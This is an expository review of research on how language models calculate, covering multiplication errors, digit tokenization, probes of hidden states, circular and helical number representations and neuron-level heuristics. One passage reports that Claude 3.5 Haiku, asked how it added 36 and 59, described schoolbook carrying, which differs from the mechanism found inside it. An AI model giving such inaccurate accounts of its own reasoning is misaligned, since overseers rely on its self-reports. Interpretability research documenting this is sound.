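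When models multiply incorrectly, their answers are often close to the correct ones. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplications with factors of up to four digits. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1 per cent on average. When the tens digit was wrong, its parity (odd or even) was still correct in 92.7 per cent of cases. Guessing randomly among the nine wrong digits would give 44.4 per cent, because only four of them have the correct parity. So 1672 is a more typical error than 1682 for 47 × 36, which is 1692.

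A number's last digit and the parity of its tens digit determine its remainder after division by 20, so Qwen3.5-2B may compute this remainder more reliably than the whole product. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents numbers with several repeating patterns, one of which tracks parity, but they did not examine its hidden states. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 per cent of the errors were off by one, which looks more like a problem with carrying. However, Wen and colleagues' formula did not generalise to products of two-digit numbers, where it fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate would.

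Single-digit tokens don't always produce the parity pattern. Gemma 4 E2B also has them and didn't show it. Llama 3.2 3B, which has three-digit tokens, didn't show it either, even when the researchers put spaces between the digits to give each its own token. These comparisons are weak, because both models solved fewer than 30 per cent of the problems and many of their errors may have been guesses.

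A well-known comparison error is the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni attributes it to the tokens 9|.|11 and 9|.|9, which can lead the model to compare 11 with 9. This is plausible for tokenizers that keep "11" whole. But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, as does section 9.11 of a document, so a model with single-digit tokens could learn the same mistake from its training data.

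Ni also found that Claude Opus 4.6 could accurately compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni attributes these results to the models' tokenizers. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference is responsible.

### Current models with and without written working

Current models' ability to calculate depends heavily on whether they can write out their working. Ni tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high thinking, where thinking is the text a model produces before its answer. The test, Number Cookbook, includes adding, comparing and converting whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. On longer numbers, accuracy rose from 63.4 per cent with minimal thinking to 85.0 per cent with high thinking, which used 21 times as many tokens per request. On shorter numbers, accuracy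 fell from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent. Thinking does not change how the tokenizer splits the question, so the split was not what limited accuracy on longer numbers with minimal thinking.

Writing out the steps helps small models less reliably. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. This addition involves no carry, and Qwen3 tokenizes each digit separately, so neither carries nor multi-digit tokens explain the error.

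Giving models the procedure doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave models a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and tested them on sums of 5 to 35 digits. Accuracy still fell as the sums got longer. One model recorded the right carry in only 49 per cent of its steps, about the same as if it had always given the same answer.

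Leading models now do far better. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems. Some were additions, with numbers between 10 and 1,000 digits long, and the rest were multiplications, with factors of between 2 and 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and missed only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, the largest being 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

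These results support the view that scale and reasoning have made digit splitting a minor problem for the best models. GPT-5.5 groups digits from the left, just as GPT-3.5 did, and GPT-6.1 Sol probably does too if it kept the tokenizer of earlier GPT-6 models. This grouping made 92 per cent of GPT-3.5's longer answers wrong, but later models can multiply 20-digit numbers despite it. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) still lists arithmetic inconsistencies among the weaknesses that persist despite scaling, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2022.

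The problem is significant for some models. In Mohsenvand's test, five open-weight models solved between 149 and 199 problems, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 121. The five models' failures came mostly from running out of tokens on the longest problems. GPT-6.1 Sol gave only three wrong answers, but they looked exactly like its correct ones, so a user could not have spotted them without checking. These tests allowed long written working, so they do not show how well the newest models calculate without it.

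A calculator removes most of the remaining errors. In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, usually a short Python script. It still made errors when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

In Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, ordinary software lines up the digits and shows a small model only three cells at a time. The model, a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B trained on the 2,446 possible views, returns a digit and a carry. It solved all 220 problems, whereas the original model solved 23. The software handles alignment and length, so the model only has to learn a finite set of small steps.

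A model can be strong at mathematics but weak at unaided calculation. AI systems have won medals at international mathematics competitions and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. In such work, a model can write out its steps, check them and use tools. When asked for just the answer to a 50-digit sum, it must get every digit right with little or no chance to revise. Ni's results show a similar split on easier problems. GPT-5.4 had the lowest scores of the three model families on Number Cookbook but the highest on school-level word problems, at 96.8 per cent. Gemini 3 with minimal thinking scored 92.5 per cent on Number Cookbook's shorter numbers but only 26.4 per cent on the word problems.

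## Whether the input split or the output unit shapes the model

How a tokenizer splits numbers affects both how they are represented in the input and how much of an answer the model must produce at once. The comma experiments on GPT-3.5 mixed these two effects, so separating them requires models that use different tokens for input and output.

### One choice among 1,000 or three among ten

For 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens predicts "578" in one step from 1,000 candidates. A model with single-digit tokens predicts three digits in turn, each from ten candidates, and when it predicts the 8, its input already includes the 5 and the 7.

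Random guessing is equally likely to get a three-digit number right whether the model outputs one three-digit token or three single digits, since (1/10)³ is 1/1,000. The total training loss can also be the same. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to a first digit of 5 and a second digit of 7, and equal probability to every possible last digit. If it outputs three-digit tokens, its probability is spread evenly over 570 to 579, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. If it outputs single digits, its three losses are 0, 0 and 2.3.

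When the model outputs a number as single digits, all of the loss comes from the last digit, so training can correct that digit separately. When it outputs the number as one token, 579 and 123 are both just wrong answers, and the model gets no credit for the two digits that 579 has right. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* therefore argues that a tokenizer defines part of the task a model learns, as well as the format of its input.

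### Training with separate input and output tokens

In that paper, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained small transformers from scratch on sums of two numbers, with results up to 999. Every model had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary containing all the numbers from 0 to 999, so the researchers could write the operands either as whole numbers or as single digits, and choose the answer's format independently. They computed the loss only on the answer. They trained 720 models, using 10 random seeds and 18 training settings for each of the four combinations of formats.

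They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes one digit at a time then starts with the units and never needs a carry from digits it hasn't written yet.

The table gives the share of 500 test problems that the models solved, averaged over the five best checkpoints (saved copies of a model) for each combination. The last column shows which digits of the answer a linear probe could read from the last layer at the equals sign, before the model had written anything.

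| Operands | Answer | Exact-match accuracy | Standard deviation | Readable digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 0.000 | Units |
| Single digits | One token | 0.989 | 0.012 | All three |
| One token each | Single digits | 0.986 | 0.009 | Units |
| One token each | One token | 0.853 | 0.050 | All three, but units less reliably |

The paper concludes that the output tokens drive performance and that the input tokens hardly matter, but the accuracy figures do not support the claim about input. When the answer is one token, splitting the operands into digits raises accuracy from 0.853 to 0.989. Splitting only the answer raises it to 0.986. Either split removes most of the errors, and only models with neither do badly. The gain from splitting the operands is not due to a single lucky run, because the worst of those five checkpoints scored 0.968 and the best with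 neither split scored 0.894.

A likely reason is that a model with whole-number tokens has to learn each number's last digit from examples, such as that "347" ends in 7, while a model that reads single digits gets it directly.

The training curves support the paper's conclusion more strongly. With the best training settings, models that wrote single digits learned the task quickly with every seed, whereas models that wrote whole answers often failed to. Selecting only the five best checkpoints leaves out those failures. So the output token may largely determine how reliably training succeeds, while the accuracy of the best models depends on both the input split and the output token.

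When the researchers repeated the experiment with digits in the normal order, splitting the answer mattered more than splitting the operands. Averaged over the four best checkpoints for each combination, accuracy was about 0.90 with no splitting, 0.96 with only the operands split, and 1.00 whenever the answer was split. These averages are noisy. The models with no splitting averaged 0.853 in one experiment and 0.899 in the other, even though digit order makes no real difference to them, since reversing a one-token number only relabels it.

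Other experiments suggest that the output token is only part of the explanation. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained models of 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers written with one digit per token. Without spaces between the digits, the model solved 1 per cent of problems. With a space token between them, three models solved 89, 80 and 78 per cent. Satariyan and colleagues suspect that the spaces help because the hidden state for a space has no digit to represent, so the model can use it to work out the next digit. The 1 per cent comes from a single run, and the spaces were in both the operands and the answer, so this experiment does not isolate the input either, but it does show that two tasks with single-digit output can differ greatly in difficulty.

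The effect of larger output tokens can also reverse in larger models. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) varied input and output token size separately on strings of three characters generated by an artificial grammar. Reading three characters at a time helped models of every size. Predicting three at a time hurt a model with 2.4 million parameters but helped one with 85 million. On ordinary text, a 400-million-parameter model with a much larger input vocabulary matched the training loss of a standard model with a billion parameters. These gains came from adding information about neighbouring tokens, which is different from hiding digits inside a whole-number token. Still, the results show that input tokenization can matter a great deal, and that a result from a 3.4-million-parameter model may not hold for larger ones.

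### What a model computes before it answers

The stronger evidence that the output token shapes the model comes from hidden states. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose a *minimal computation hypothesis*, which says that models compute what they need to predict the next token and that training puts no direct pressure on them to compute more. If so, a model that writes one digit at a time should represent only the first digit of the answer at the equals sign, and a probe for later digits should do no better than chance. A model that writes a three-digit answer as one token should represent all three digits at that point.

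The probe results confirmed both predictions in the reversed-digit experiment. In models that wrote the answer one digit at a time, probes could read the units digit from the last layer. Against a chance level of 10 per cent, probes for the tens were right 11 or 12 per cent of the time, depending on how the operands were split, and probes for the hundreds 10 or 18 per cent. In models that wrote whole answers, probes could read all three digits from the last layer. Whichever way the operands were split, which digits the probes could read depended on whether the model wrote single digits or whole answers.

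A last-layer state that reliably produces "578" must contain all three digits in some form, so the finding for whole answers is almost inevitable. The finding for single digits is more informative, because a model could compute the tens digit early.

Probes can miss information that has an unexpected form. In the models with no splitting, a probe that looked for each digit on a circle failed, although a more flexible one could read the digits. But a flexible probe can also compute information that the model has not. One found some trace of the tens and hundreds in the middle layers of models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits. The researchers think the probe was partly doing the addition itself, because the signal had disappeared by the last layer.

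### Digits the task needs but the loss does not reward

Reversing the digits removes the need to anticipate carries. When 147 + 255 = 402 is written in the usual order, the loss at the first position scores only the 4, but the model needs information about later digits to predict it, because a carry starts in the units.

With digits in the normal order, the models that wrote single digits did represent some of that information. Probes at the equals sign gave these results:

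| Operands | Tens, the second digit written | Units, the third digit written |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| One token each | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The tens digit was easier to read than the units digit in both cases, as expected if the models were anticipating a carry, which comes directly from the tens column. But a carry alone does not explain the results. For random operands, someone who knows whether the tens column produces a carry can guess the tens digit correctly about 19 per cent of the time, because low digits are more likely after a carry. Models with whole operands represented far more about the tens digit than that.

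The table also weakens the claim that internal representations do not depend on the input. Both kinds of model output the same tokens, and the checkpoints in both rows solved every test problem, but a probe could read the units more than four times as often when the operands were not split.

The paper's claim that a model gets no reward at the equals sign for knowing later digits is true only of the loss at that position. When a model writes the second digit, it can use hidden states from earlier positions, so training on the second digit also adjusts how the model computes those states. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a hidden state can come to contain information about future tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something now because it will help later. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps with the current token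 also happens to help with later ones.

To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained models while blocking the influence of later losses on earlier hidden states. The effect on ordinary text was small for GPT-2 but grew with model size, and on multiplication it could be large. With single-digit tokens in reversed order, a normally trained model solved 99 per cent of multiplications of a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, while a model trained without the influence of later losses solved 26 per cent. So even when digits are reversed, a model can benefit from preparing for later ones if the task is harder than addition.

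Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann favour the breadcrumbs explanation for their addition models. They did not block the influence of later losses, so their results cannot rule out pre-caching.

Pretrained models show a similar, limited ability to look ahead. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, probed three models just before they wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which use single-digit tokens, probes could read the first digit well and the second partly, but identified the third less than 24 per cent of the time. In Llama 3 8B, which writes all three digits as one token, the probes could read all three.

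The researchers propose that models predict a carry from only the next pair of digits to the right. For 147 + 293, this is enough, because the tens add up to 13 and there must be a carry. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units and the model's prediction is a guess. In tests designed to separate these cases, Mistral and Gemma made most of their errors on the first digit when the tens added up to 9.

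By the paper's calculation, a model that looks one digit ahead should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the measured 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. The match is looser than it seems because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when a sum of 9 is the most common and comes up in a tenth of random pairs. A model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95 per cent of the time, and Gemma did better than that.

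Longer output tokens shift this problem but don't remove it. When Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama 3 six-digit sums, it had to generate the first three digits of the answer as one token before the last three. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry into the first token starts in the tens place, two places to the right of that token's last digit. Llama 3's accuracy on that digit fell sharply on such problems, but not when the carry started in the hundreds place, right next to it.

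### Separate circuits for each digit position

*Modular Arithmetic* found that pretrained models with three-digit tokens compute much of an arithmetic answer digit by digit, even though they write a number such as "578" as one token. It searched Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B for neurons whose activity depended mainly on the digits in one column. The paper calls each column's set of neurons a *circuit*, with one each for the units, tens and hundreds.

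The researchers then tested the circuits with causal interventions. While a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units circuit with activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the circuit controls only the units, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, these interventions produced the predicted answer for addition in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Success rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, as low as 7.5 per cent for the tens in subtraction. When an intervention made a new answer more likely, that answer was usually the predicted one.

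In Llama 3 8B, the three addition circuits together took up about 60 per cent of the neurons in the relevant part of each layer, so they are not small, specialised components. They do not seem to handle carries. When the researchers inserted activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer shifted mainly to 572, which has the new units digit but no carry into the tens.

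The same paper reports different results for Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. When the model is about to write the hundreds digit, its hundreds circuit includes 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each layer. The tens circuit is large in only a few layers, and there is no units circuit. The paper's abstract says that digit circuits exist regardless of tokenization, while the 2026 paper says that models with single-digit tokens develop only one such circuit. Gemma's results fall between these descriptions and fit a model that writes one digit while checking the next for a carry.

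This pattern is consistent with the view that output tokens determine how many digits a model computes at once. The evidence is indirect, because Gemma and Llama also read numbers differently and had different training data. It does not explain why models with three-digit tokens work in decimal columns, since their output does not require it. Token size can also affect what kind of number structure a model learns. In *Convergent Evolution*, a model trained on six-digit sums developed periodic features with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit ones.

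### Comparisons between models

If output tokens change the task, an arithmetic test may compare models that learned different tasks. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* surveyed how often researchers take this into account in 120 papers on numeric reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

| How the paper treats number tokenization | Papers |
|---|---|
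| Mentions it | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning it | 83 |
| Tests only one kind of model, without mentioning it | 20 |
| Does not mention it, and at least one model's tokenizer is undisclosed | 6 |

Of the surveyed papers, 69 per cent made comparisons that tokenization could have affected, without disclosing this. Their conclusions may still be correct. The survey did not measure how much tokenization changed any result, and the effect is probably small when models can write out their working. The survey also selected papers by searching titles for keywords and classified them by hand.

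They recommend that researchers report how each model tokenizes numbers and, where possible, compare models that use the same scheme. These steps would reveal the problem but not solve it, because models with different tokenizers usually differ in other ways too.

The fourteen matched models from Altıntaş and colleagues avoid most of these differences. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, but that was roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the model that reads individual bytes and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. The accompanying tests are multiple-choice and include only 20 basic arithmetic questions, before variations in wording and format. Each model also uses the same tokenizer for reading and writing, so even a clear difference between two models would not show whether the input split or the output unit caused it.

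## Numbers represented as circles and helices

*Modular Arithmetic* found digit circuits in Llama 3 8B, and the model's hidden states also have a decimal structure. In this model and many others, researchers have found numbers arranged around several circles at once, with periods such as 10 and 100. Numbers that differ by a multiple of a circle's period share a position on that circle, even when the tokenizer gives every number a single token.

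### Positions on several circles

A circle with period T places the number n at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The point moves once around the circle each time n increases by T. With periods of 10 and 100, three numbers have these positions:

| Number | Angle, period 10 | Coordinates | Angle, period 100 | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 133.2° | (−0.68, 0.73) |
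| 38 | 288° | (0.31, −0.95) | 136.8° | (−0.73, 0.68) |
| 47 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 169.2° | (−0.98, 0.19) |

The numbers 37 and 47 coincide on the circle with period 10 because both end in 7, but they are 36° apart on the circle with period 100. The numbers 37 and 38 are easy to tell apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, where a little noise could confuse them. Together, the two circles give every whole number from 0 to 99 its own pair of positions. However, 137 has the same pair as 37, so a model needs something else to represent the hundreds.

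*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes positions on the circles as remainders. The number 17 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 7 and 17 when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 100 already has a place for each number up to 99, but Goodfire suggests that the other circles make up for its imprecision. On the circle with period 2, for example, 17 is directly opposite 16 and 18, which are right next to it on the circle with period 100.

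Circles also suit addition, because the angles add up. For 37 + 47 on the small circle, 252° + 252° is 504°, or 144° after a full turn. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 84. On the large circle, 133.2° + 169.2° is 302.4°, the position of 84 itself, so no separate carrying step is needed. A network could compute the new position from the old coordinates with identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

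This involves multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which a linear operation cannot do.

### A helix for addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined four circles with a straight line. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]ᵀ,

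where C is a matrix fitted to the model's states. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix, shaped like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles a generalized helix. Only eight of its nine terms do any work, because the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

The researchers chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in a Fourier transform of the states. They chose a period of 100 because its Fourier component was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, so the transform alone would have been weak evidence for a period of 2.

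Causal interventions provide stronger evidence. Most of them tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J has a single token for each of these numbers and for each answer. In one type of test, researchers give the model a problem such as 20 + 5 and replace its state for 20 with the state that the helix formula gives for 37. They then measure how much the score for 42 rises. The model converts each token's score into a probability.

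The table gives the largest rise at any layer for this and five other tasks. It compares the helix with GPT-J's real state, with a polynomial in a, and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the states vary most. The helix, the polynomial and PCA each had nine terms or directions.

| Task | Real state | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
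| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduced about 86 per cent of the real state's effect. The circles without the line reproduced 82 per cent, so they account for most of the helix's effect. Removing the helix from the state damaged addition about as much as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, which rules out the explanation that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything.

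The helix does worse than PCA on the division, multiplication and equation tasks, so GPT-J's states contain some numerical structure that the helix misses. The helix may also not extend to larger numbers, since the direction along which the states vary most has a sharp break at 100. Splitting numbers into several tokens cannot be the cause of this break, because 99 and 100 are both single tokens in GPT-J.

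Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotating these circles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. Attention, mainly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for both numbers to the last token of the problem. The small networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. The researchers found each of these stages but could not isolate the step that multiplies the coordinates. The evidence was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which may use additional methods.

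Adding numbers along a straight line would be simpler, but it requires great precision. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's internal states for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80 per cent.

GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the circular representation. About 74 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Numbers that are 10 apart share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the largest circle and the line can distinguish them. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, which counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that the model was failing to carry.

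### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) looked for a separate circle for each decimal digit position. For each position, they trained a linear probe to output the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)) when the digit was t, and they read the predicted digit from the angle of the output. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

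The probes identified every digit correctly for 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. The researchers then repeated the test with digits in other bases. In base 8, for example, 37 is written as 45, so the probes had to identify a 4 and a 5. Accuracy was 20 per cent or less in most other bases. It was higher in base 5, but still far below base 10.

The decimal structure appears in both Mistral, which has one token per digit, and Llama 3, which has up to three digits per token, so it does not depend on the tokenizer separating the digits. The probes read the state at a number's last token, so in Mistral, and for four-digit numbers in Llama 3, they also recovered digits that appeared in earlier tokens.

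A single circle with 2,000 positions identified fewer than 1 per cent of the numbers. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18° apart, so the result shows that the models have no large circle precise enough to identify a number, though they could still have a less precise one.

Digit circles differ from the circles in the helix. Every number from 30 to 39 has the same tens digit, so a tens-digit circle places all ten at 108°. The helix's period-100 circle, which does not represent individual digits, spreads them evenly from 108° to 140.4°. However, Levy and Geva's accuracy figures are consistent with either circle. A linear probe can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, which puts all ten numbers within 16.2° of 108°. Digits are 36° apart, so without noise the probe would read every tens digit correctly from the period-100 circle.

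Levy and Geva also use Llama 3's mistakes as evidence. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If the errors came from noise in a representation of the total value, the closer answers should be more likely.

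When Llama 3 had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94 per cent of the time when the units digit differed, 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds. If it compared positions on a number line, it should have done best on the hundreds, where the numbers are furthest apart.

Wrong carries could also explain the scattered errors, though. An answer of 823 instead of 833, for example, is off by one in the tens column. Wen and colleagues attributed errors in Qwen3's ten-digit sums to noisy carries of this kind.

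Levy and Geva tested whether the model uses the digit circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. Flipping the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. They intervened at layer 3 of Llama 3 while the model worked on problems such as 375 + 0. The output was exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and about half the outputs were close to it. A similar intervention along a line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The digit probes therefore find something that affects the output, but because exact success was rare, the model may also hold other copies of the number.

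### Heuristics and parallel paths

On a rival account, models have no general method for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some plausible answers.

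When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, for example when the first number is even, or to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. Each neuron contributes only a little, but 158 fits more of these conditions than other answers.

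About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic. The researchers matched 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one rule. A match required only 60 per cent overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems that fitted the rule, so many of the matches are approximate.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the affected problems because several unrelated rules apply to each one. Problems it ordinarily got wrong activated slightly more of these neurons on average than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from having too few rules, but the neurons raised the correct answer's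 score less.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a third pattern, found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

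Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers trace the paths through a replacement model, in which more interpretable components approximate parts of the original. Some of what they see could therefore be an artefact of the replacement.

### Where the accounts conflict

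These accounts largely agree. A rule about remainders after division by 10, a circle with period 10 and Claude's precise path all group numbers by their last digit. Claude's rough estimate could come from a large circle or a line.

A neuron that appears to follow a range rule may be responding to part of a circle. For example, a neuron that responds to the part of the period-100 circle within 54° of the position of 65 would respond to the numbers from 50 to 80. It would look like a range detector if researchers tested it only on numbers below 100, but it would also respond from 150 to 180 and from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues tested problems with numbers up to 300, so a single circle with period 100 would not explain the neuron they found that responds to results between 150 and 180.

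The main disagreement is whether the neurons carry out a single method. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence of steps that works for any pair of numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules and regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism. Both studied GPT-J, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance with the real inputs. Rules that the helix does not describe could account for some of the remaining quarter.

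*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how both descriptions can be true of the same neurons. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons, that add numbers in both ordinary sums and calendar questions. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

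Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period write to the same circle, and their outputs add up to an arrow that points to the position of the sum. Alone, each neuron looks like a heuristic, such as one that responds only when both numbers are even. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 made Llama less certain about neighbouring answers, as one would expect if the small circles make positions on the larger ones more precise.

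In the same experiments, Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of the sum from a calendar question into an ordinary addition problem. When the sum was 14, the model became more likely to answer 14, but also 114. This is a direct effect of folding, since the two numbers have the same position on all six circles.

The circles are only part of the mechanism. To change Llama's answer by moving the sum around the circles, researchers had to make them ten times larger than normal. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a single label for such a mechanism hides several interacting parts. This view fits the evidence better than treating the mechanism as either one algorithm or a list of unrelated rules.

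Less is known about models that read one digit at a time. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that read each small number as a single token, and both groups note that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently. Such a model would first have to combine the digits.

### Agreement across model families

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025, revised 2026), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues first compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they calculated how similar each number's embedding is to every other number's, then checked how closely these patterns of similarity matched across models. The patterns matched more closely for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although some of the Phi models matched the others less well.

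They also applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models, which was not the case for the word pieces. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the exact number has no special meaning.

The title calls these representations universal, but all the models studied have a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so their agreement does not show that models with single-digit tokens have the same frequencies. The study also left out models with more than 30 billion parameters and models trained mainly on languages other than English.

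To follow numbers through the layers, Štefánik and colleagues designed a probe made of waves. For a hidden state h, it gives each candidate number r from 0 to 999 the score

score(r) = Σⱼ aⱼ · sin(φⱼ + fⱼ·r) · (wⱼ · h),

and predicts the number with the highest score. Training sets the strength a, starting point φ and frequency f of each wave, as well as the direction w that determines how much the wave counts for a given state. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each number and has nothing to go on for a number missing from its training data. The waves cover every number, so this probe can recognize numbers it has never seen.

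The researchers tested the probe on held-out numbers in recipes, legal dates, mathematics problems and medical codes. Across six models, its accuracy was above 90 per cent in most layers and was lowest mainly in the first and last. A probe trained on all of a model's layers except one middle layer was also close to 100 per cent accurate on that layer, so the representation changes little between the middle layers.

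In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text worked on both natural text and arithmetic templates, while probes trained on templates worked well only on templates. Much of the earlier evidence for circles comes from isolated numbers or prompts such as "a + b =". A probe trained on such prompts may rely on features of the template, so its accuracy there does not show that it can decode numbers in other text.

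### Reading a long number from its last token

Štefánik and colleagues also tested numbers that the tokenizer splits. They put numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles published after the models' training data ended, then used probes to try to recover every token of the number from the hidden state at the last one. If Llama tokenizes a number as 482|137|905|264, for example, they would try to recover 482, 137 and 905 from the hidden state at "264".

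In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe on the last token's state recovered the immediately preceding piece with 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth preceding piece. The model therefore combines much of a split number in the last token's state when the number is below a billion. For longer numbers, the probe cannot recover all the pieces from that state.

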